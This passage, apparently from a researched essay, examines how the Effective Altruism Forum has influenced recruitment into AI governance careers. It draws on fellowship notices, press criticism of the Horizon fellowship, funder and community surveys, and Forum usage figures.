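The guides also served to recruit people. Flynn's post gave a contact address for people who thought they could do the research, advertised FHI's vacancies and mentioned that 80,000 Hours was trying out a specialist career coach. In a comment under the post, 80,000 Hours urged anyone in effective altruism who wanted to work on AI policy to apply for coaching, and said it had often been able to make introductions. Sixteen months later, the coaching had a permanent specialist, and the 2019 post invited American citizens to get in touch.

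Many people take a course next. 80,000 Hours recommends one from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. The course takes six days full time, and its alumni have gone on to GovAI, CSET and the policy teams of AI companies. Courses can also use Forum posts as teaching material. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Some talent needs in AI governance* is a recording of a Forum post on hiring, made as a reading for its governance course.

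In July 2021 Open Philanthropy announced its Technology Policy Fellowship on the Forum, with applications open until 15 September. Fellows would get training, mentoring and help finding a full-time placement at a federal agency, congressional office or Washington think tank, with all costs covered. Placements would last 6 or 12 months and could be renewed once. Recent graduates could apply for junior posts at think tanks, and people with several years of relevant experience could apply for government placements.

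Applicants did not need a background in policy. Open Philanthropy said it would weigh personality and communication more heavily than knowledge, because it could teach people how congressional committees work but could not easily change how they dealt with colleagues. It did look for "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". In Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the Forum, staff compared the programme with older fellowships and said they were particularly excited to support people who shared its focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies. One application prompt, quoted in a thread on the *Technology Policy Fellowship*, asked applicants how their interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals.

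The Forum was a sensible place to advertise the programme, since many of its readers already held longtermist views. But it only carried the notice, and an applicant might have heard of the programme from an 80,000 Hours adviser anyway. Open Philanthropy provided the money, training and contacts.

Open Philanthropy no longer runs the fellowship and directs people to its grants for career changes. In a Forum post, *AI governance talent profiles I'd like to see apply for OP funding*, Julian Hazell (2023) described the applicants he wanted for those grants. The grants can pay for graduate study, unpaid internships or a period of self-study. People with this kind of preparation can then respond to job notices such as the one from Rethink Priorities in June 2023.

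### What employers want and how many people they hire

In the same month as that notice, Sam Clarke reported in *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023) on interviews with people who were hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. Clarke found that every organisation wanted people for "policy development", meaning making concrete proposals about what governments or companies should do. Demand was high because chances to put policies in place had begun to come up more often. Supply was low because few people can judge whether a policy would do good overall and also know which office should use which legal authority to adopt it, what could go wrong and how to prevent that.

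Clarke spoke to only a "small number" of employers and did not say how many, though a commenter asked. None came from government. One reader thought the AI safety community underrated official institutions such as the OECD, whose AI teams are small but can achieve a great deal. Another, who had judged a contest for AI policy proposals, said entrants tended to forget the people who would have to comply, and that one of the best policy researchers they knew had once worked in a warehouse.

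Employers also told Clarke that junior researchers knew too few facts about law, policymaking and AI, and spent too much time on "context", by which Clarke meant who in the field was working on what. By contrast, the blogger gergo (2025) argued in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, based on conversations with dozens of them at EA conferences, that many had the skills but were rejected early because they lacked context. For gergo, context includes the movement's vocabulary, books, leading figures and history, as well as time spent on the Forum.

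Clarke and gergo may both be right about different people. A young researcher who has read the Forum for years can easily have too much context, while a 45-year-old lawyer who has just taken an introductory course can have too little. However, Clarke's evidence comes from employers, while gergo inferred employers' reasons mainly from applicants, many of whom had received no feedback. David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety group, commented that insider language did not matter to him, but he did want people to have thought seriously about AI risk and to expect advanced AI fairly soon. Another commenter said that age discrimination and left-leaning politics also kept people out, but a 50-year-old in the field disputed both claims.

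gergo guessed that organisations fill 30–50% of paid roles without an open hiring round, through referrals, small contracts or volunteering that turns into a job. Another commenter, Conor Barnes, put the figure above 80% for senior posts and around 20% for junior ones. If either is close, a person who only answers advertisements misses a large share of the jobs, and a senior person misses most of them.

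Many applicants complain that career advice has not caught up with this market. By March 2019 the Forum had a post, *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, about how hard such jobs were to get. The later *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* questions the habit of telling people to apply even if they don't meet the criteria. Its author joked about warning unsure applicants that "our inbox will be full by lunch", and would try personal contacts before running an open hiring round.

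The available numbers support the complaint, but they come from EA jobs in general, and none is an acceptance rate for AI governance. A staff member recalled that one hiring round for career advisers drew around 500 applicants. In *Applying to EA orgs?*, Farestvedt and Williamson (2025) report that one of them applied to 16 organisations and spent over 100 hours on the search before being hired, despite having already held four part-time roles in the movement.

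In defence of the usual advice, the same staff member pointed out that 80,000 Hours' job board listed 715 jobs and that perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 people consider themselves effective altruists. If 1,000 of them were looking for work, each would have to apply for about 70 jobs before every listing had 100 applications from within the movement. Many good jobs must therefore get few applications from Forum readers. This helps someone choosing where to apply, but outsiders apply for those jobs too.

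80,000 Hours has been open about how hard these jobs are to get. It called research posts very competitive in 2021, and in 2023 it said that some of its six categories might have no openings. Part of the problem is that readers can easily mistake "room for hundreds", which describes how many people could be useful, for a number of vacancies. They could misread Flynn's post in the same way, because it says that anyone who wants to work in the field is wanted there, although it adds that most of them will have to wait.

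### Fellows in government

Outside criticism has focused on the applicants who are accepted. In October 2023 Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022, and Horizon's fellowship appears to be the successor to the one advertised on the Forum. The three senators leading the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such placements.

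Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that the network's concern with speculative dangers would distract lawmakers from present ones, such as bias and misinformation. She also feared that licences for advanced AI, which some experts funded by Open Philanthropy supported, would entrench the leading companies. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its main funder had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

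Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in selecting fellows, even while Horizon's founders ran the programme as its consultants. He denied that money was a motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. Both men pointed out that other organisations also pay for technology fellows in Congress.

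The 2021 Forum notice lists alignment with longtermist priorities as a criterion. Bordelon also found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document seeking candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though they did not need to hold any particular worldview. That wording was no longer on Horizon's website by the time of the article. Zwetsloot's description may well have been accurate in 2023, and a person can be interested in catastrophic risk without thinking it likely. But the original programme publicly stated a preference for people with a certain outlook.

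There is less evidence about what the fellows changed. Photographs show at least two of them at a closed Senate meeting on AI, but several of the offices said their fellows worked under senior staff or had little to do with AI policy. Fortune (2023) summarised the story as an organisation "covertly" wielding influence. That is too strong, because the programme listed its fellows on its website, though some critics wanted fuller disclosure of who was paying.

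Forum readers disagreed in the comments on *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*. Several accused the press of ignoring years of published arguments about AI risk. One replied that those arguments were written for people who already accepted their premises. Another thought the conflict-of-interest charge was entirely reasonable, but guessed with 70% confidence that Horizon would look no worse than other corporate and foundation programmes on Capitol Hill.

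Criticism of Horizon has continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon has placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, so it does not obviously favour a party. A person close to the institute said the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism itself. Still, at least two had worked on export controls, which many effective altruists support, and both received offers to stay in government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which argues for donating to Horizon, says that every fellow who finished the programme has remained in policy or public service. Donors can take that as proof that the fellowship works, but it is also why critics want to know how Horizon chooses its fellows.

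## What surveys, usage figures and personal accounts show about the Forum's influence

A job notice on the Forum shows that an employer wanted Forum readers to see it, but not that anyone took the job because of it. Several organisations have asked people what brought them into this work. The most thorough survey came from Open Philanthropy, which had paid for much of the recruitment it was studying.

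### The funder's survey of 2020

Eli Rose's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021) reported how 217 people came to do longtermist work or to consider it. Only people whom Open Philanthropy invited could take part. It asked well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people with promising careers, and some of these advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people between September and November 2020 and offered them $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Roughly 90% replied.

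Rose grouped the respondents by field, with a separate group for AI policy, but put AI forecasters and some AI company staff in a miscellaneous group. About 15% of respondents had clear interests in more than one field. The published credit figures combine all respondents, so they describe longtermists in general rather than people in AI governance.

Respondents first listed anything since their early teens that had helped them do more good than their peers, such as a book, a friend or a job. Most then picked the four that mattered most, giving 867 picks in total. Rose could tie about 38% of these to a particular organisation, person, piece of writing, group or website. The rest included a supportive family and an altruistic temperament. Within the 38%, organisations got about 40% of the credit, specific people 30%, written content 15%, and meetup groups and discussion platforms 10%.

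The Forum belongs in the last category, along with university groups, local groups and other websites. The whole category got about 4% of all picks (10% of 38%), or roughly 33 of the 867. According to Rose, the influences that did best on several measures were 80,000 Hours, CEA, EA groups, FHI, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. A second tier consisted of OpenAI, LessWrong and a rationality training centre. The Forum is in neither tier. CEA runs the Forum, but most of CEA's credit came from its conferences.

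These figures put a rough upper limit on the credit that people gave the website, but what they read there may have had more influence than that. A student who read Flynn's 2017 post, applied to FHI and got a job would probably write "FHI" or "Carrick Flynn" three years later, and the credit would go to an organisation or an individual. When respondents named coaching from 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy split the credit between 80,000 Hours and the coach. The website's own credit could also be a little higher than the figures suggest, because another 11% of all picks, such as "EA community", were too general to assign, and some of those people may have had the Forum in mind.

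The survey's timing is a bigger limitation. Rose thought that most of the influences respondents reported dated from 2015 to 2018, and the median respondent first encountered the movement's ideas in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy. Dafoe's essay appeared in the month the survey began, and Muehlhauser, Clarke and Maas wrote theirs later. Of the main posts on AI governance, only Flynn's and perhaps the 80,000 Hours notice of January 2019 came early enough to influence many of these careers. The survey therefore mostly describes how people entered the field before the Forum had much material on AI governance.

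The answers also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked the question. The 40/30/15/10 split uses only the unprompted picks. Groups and platforms got between 10% and 20% on measures that left out individual people. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents rated a list of 34 influences, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of their own. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves by leaving something out of their unprompted top four and then ranking it above an item they had included.

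Open Philanthropy's judgement also affected the results because its advisers estimated how much good each person's career would do, and some measures gave more weight to the people they considered more promising. OpenAI did much better on the weighted measures because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Everyone in the survey had impressed an adviser, so it provides little evidence about people who read the same material and lost interest, or who left because of a hostile comment thread.

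### A common influence but rarely the main one

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, and this time the results include a figure for the Forum. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) lists the influences that 329 people put in their top four without prompting. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20%, the movement's main conferences with 12% and Yudkowsky's writing with 11%. The Forum got 3% (11 people), about the same as LessWrong (12) and FHI (9).

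With so few people, the order of those three is not meaningful. Even if the sample had been random, which it was not, 11 out of 329 would be compatible with a true figure from about 2% to 6%. Bergal's team found some respondents through organisations that recruit people into the field, and warns that respondents may have had the funder's grantees in mind. Either problem would tend to raise the Forum's score, since the same team funds CEA. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, which matches the timing of the Forum's AI governance posts much better than the earlier survey did. Attribution is still a problem, because someone who read MacAskill's Forum posts could have named him instead of the Forum.

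Bergal also collected accounts from people whose work seemed especially valuable, including Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving. Brewer found 80,000 Hours through an internet search before university, then joined the EA group at Oxford. Someone there recommended a summer fellowship, which led to another at GovAI and then an application to Open Philanthropy. Brewer thought that the people at Oxford had brought forward a serious interest in AI safety by perhaps six months, and that the GovAI fellowship had helped by providing contacts and time to think. The Forum does not appear in the account. This is only one career, and a funder chose it to illustrate a case, so it proves little, but the route from website to student group to fellowship to job is similar to the one in the survey figures.

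The Forum appears more influential in surveys of the wider movement. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which let respondents choose up to three influences on their ability to do good, 38.7% chose personal contacts and 37.1% chose the 80,000 Hours website. Most respondents reported no significant interaction with the Forum in the previous year. Highly engaged people chose it more often than others did, both as a good influence on their impact and as a bad influence on their involvement. It also ranked fairly high as a place where people had changed their minds or learned something important, though some way behind 80,000 Hours, personal contacts and books.

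In 2022, 36% of highly engaged respondents said that "the online EA community" had been important in getting them involved, a category that would have included Facebook groups and other sites. When the researchers offered the Forum as a separate option in 2024, 23% of highly engaged respondents chose it, compared with 62% for 80,000 Hours. Respondents could choose several options, which partly explains why the Forum did so much better here than in the funder's top four. Only about 5% of the highly engaged had made a valuable new contact through the Forum in the past year, compared with 34% through the largest conferences. These respondents include people who mainly give to global health charities and may never have read a post on AI policy.

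In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked its users what had influenced their career plans and what had influenced them most. Fifty-nine percent said CEA had influenced their plans, and 64% called the Forum an influential CEA programme. If only people who had credited CEA were asked about its programmes, the Forum influenced about 38% of all respondents (64% of 59%). Only 7% named CEA as their most important influence, and a quarter chose the Forum as the most important CEA programme. If that quarter refers to the same 7%, the Forum was the most important influence for fewer than 2% of respondents. The summary does not make clear who answered each question, and both estimates may be too high because 80,000 Hours advertised the survey on the Forum.

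Still, the gap between 38% and 2% helps explain the other surveys. Many people get something from the Forum, but few would call it the reason for their career. A researcher could read it every week for years, learn much of what they know about the field from it, and still leave it out of a top four that includes a partner, a mentor and an employer.

### Jobs found through posts

The strongest evidence that the Forum can change a career comes from its users. Sarah Cheng (2024) published results from an August 2023 CEA survey with 609 valid responses. Among people who had never posted or commented, 14.8% had applied for a job because of the Forum and 2.6% had received an offer. Among those who had posted, the figures were 20.5% and 6.8%. If these rates hold across all 609 respondents, roughly 15 to 40 of them received an offer they attributed to the Forum.

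One respondent had written a post to show initiative while applying to an organisation. The application failed, but someone at a different organisation read the post and encouraged the respondent to apply there. The respondent now works there but had not planned to apply, which suggests they might not have got the job without the post. CEA removed identifying details and had ChatGPT rewrite the comments in a neutral style, so it is unclear whether the job was in AI governance.

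For most of the offers, there is even less evidence that the Forum made a difference. A reader who applied after seeing a notice there might have found the same vacancy on the 80,000 Hours job board a day later. The higher rate of offers among people who post is also hard to interpret, because someone with useful expertise is more likely both to write about it and to get hired. Nobody compared the respondents with similar people who had not used the site.

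Respondents were also unusually engaged with effective altruism. Nearly 79% described their engagement as considerable or high, against 49% in the wider EA Survey. Rethink Priorities adjusted the results for engagement, gender, frequency of visits, and whether people had posted or commented. That would correct for having too many daily readers in the sample, but it would not correct the results if people who got a job through the site were more willing to answer. Cheng did not double-check the original analysis, which a former colleague had done.

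Another respondent found the Forum most useful for looking through people's past posts, especially when assessing grant applicants. Career surveys would usually miss this kind of influence, because the applicant would credit the grant or the funder and might never learn that an old post had helped.

CEA invited users to answer an updated version in *Take the 2024 EA Forum user survey* (2024). The comments it later quoted included similar accounts. One person had shared a post, was encouraged to apply for a role and was offered it. Another had no EA group nearby and took part in the movement mainly through the Forum, which may have given them some of what the Oxford group gave Brewer.

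### How many people use the site

In the year to 4 September 2023, about 13,700 people used the Forum while logged in, according to Cheng, and about 4,500 did so in a given month. CEA estimated the total at 20,000 to 30,000, since logged-out visitors made up about half the traffic. Only 388 people were active on at least two-thirds of days.

Cheng warned that this had been an unusual year. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, had collapsed in November 2022, and the scandal brought a surge of readers. Use of the Forum then fell from early 2023 through 2024. CEA's *EA Forum update (June 2025)* described it as fairly stable for some months. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Cheng counted stopping the decline as one of the team's achievements for 2025, because CEA had been cutting the site's staff at the same time. The team stopped aiming for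 growth on the Forum in 2026.

The fall in usage is weak evidence that the Forum became less important to AI governance. Cheng found that drama attracted the most engagement and produced the worst comment sections, so some of the lost traffic probably came from people who visited to argue about a scandal. The totals also cover every subject on the site, so they don't show whether the few hundred people who work on AI policy kept reading it.

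A commenter on the June 2025 update tried to work out whether the Forum was worth its cost. Users were spending about 240 hours a day on it. CEA had budgeted $1.3 million for an online team of six, and the equivalent of 2.5 of them worked on the Forum. The Forum's share of that budget comes to about $1,480 a day, or $6.17 per hour of use. The commenter suspected that most users would not pay this much and concluded that CEA should spend less on the site.

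Another commenter replied that the hours should be valued by the good they do for others. They assumed their own career would do at least $10 million worth of good over 40 years, or $1 million over the past four. They had spent about 500 hours on the Forum in those four years and credited it with at least 20% of their impact, which works out at $400 an hour, about 65 times the cost. The 20% is a personal impression, and the $10 million is admittedly a bold guess. The $400 is also an average over all 500 hours, so CEA cannot use it to predict the effect of spending a little less. The first commenter answered that users who really valued the site at $400 an hour should be willing to pay for it out of money they would otherwise donate.

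### Karma and later links

Karma measures the reaction to a particular post, so it might be a better guide to the influence of ideas than traffic. By mid-2026, Dafoe's 2020 essay had 262 points, nearly five times as many as the 56 for Flynn's 2017 post.

Their later use does not suggest so large a gap. 80,000 Hours adopted Flynn's term "disentanglement research", and Clarke adopted Dafoe's two models of research. Flynn's post was also at a disadvantage because it appeared before the 2018 relaunch, under a different voting system.

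Timing can also help a post. Rethink Priorities announced its survey on intermediate goals in March 2023, when the site was still busy. The announcement had 157 points when last archived, nearly three times the score of Flynn's post, even though it included none of the survey's answers. Voters may have been rewarding the effort or looking forward to the results.

Links from later posts are better evidence, because they show that an author found a use for the earlier work. Muehlhauser's 2021 post did especially well by that standard, since Rethink Priorities, Clarke and Maas all took up the question of strategic clarity. But Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in the field, so researchers had good reason to pay attention to what he thought was missing, wherever he published it.

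Links have the opposite problem from the career surveys, because they can credit the Forum with ideas that spread by other routes. Brundage, who wrote 80,000 Hours' early guide, worked at FHI, as did Flynn, so Flynn's term could easily have reached 80,000 Hours in conversation. Counting links also leaves out readers who never write on the Forum, including most of the officials and congressional staff the career guides were meant to produce.
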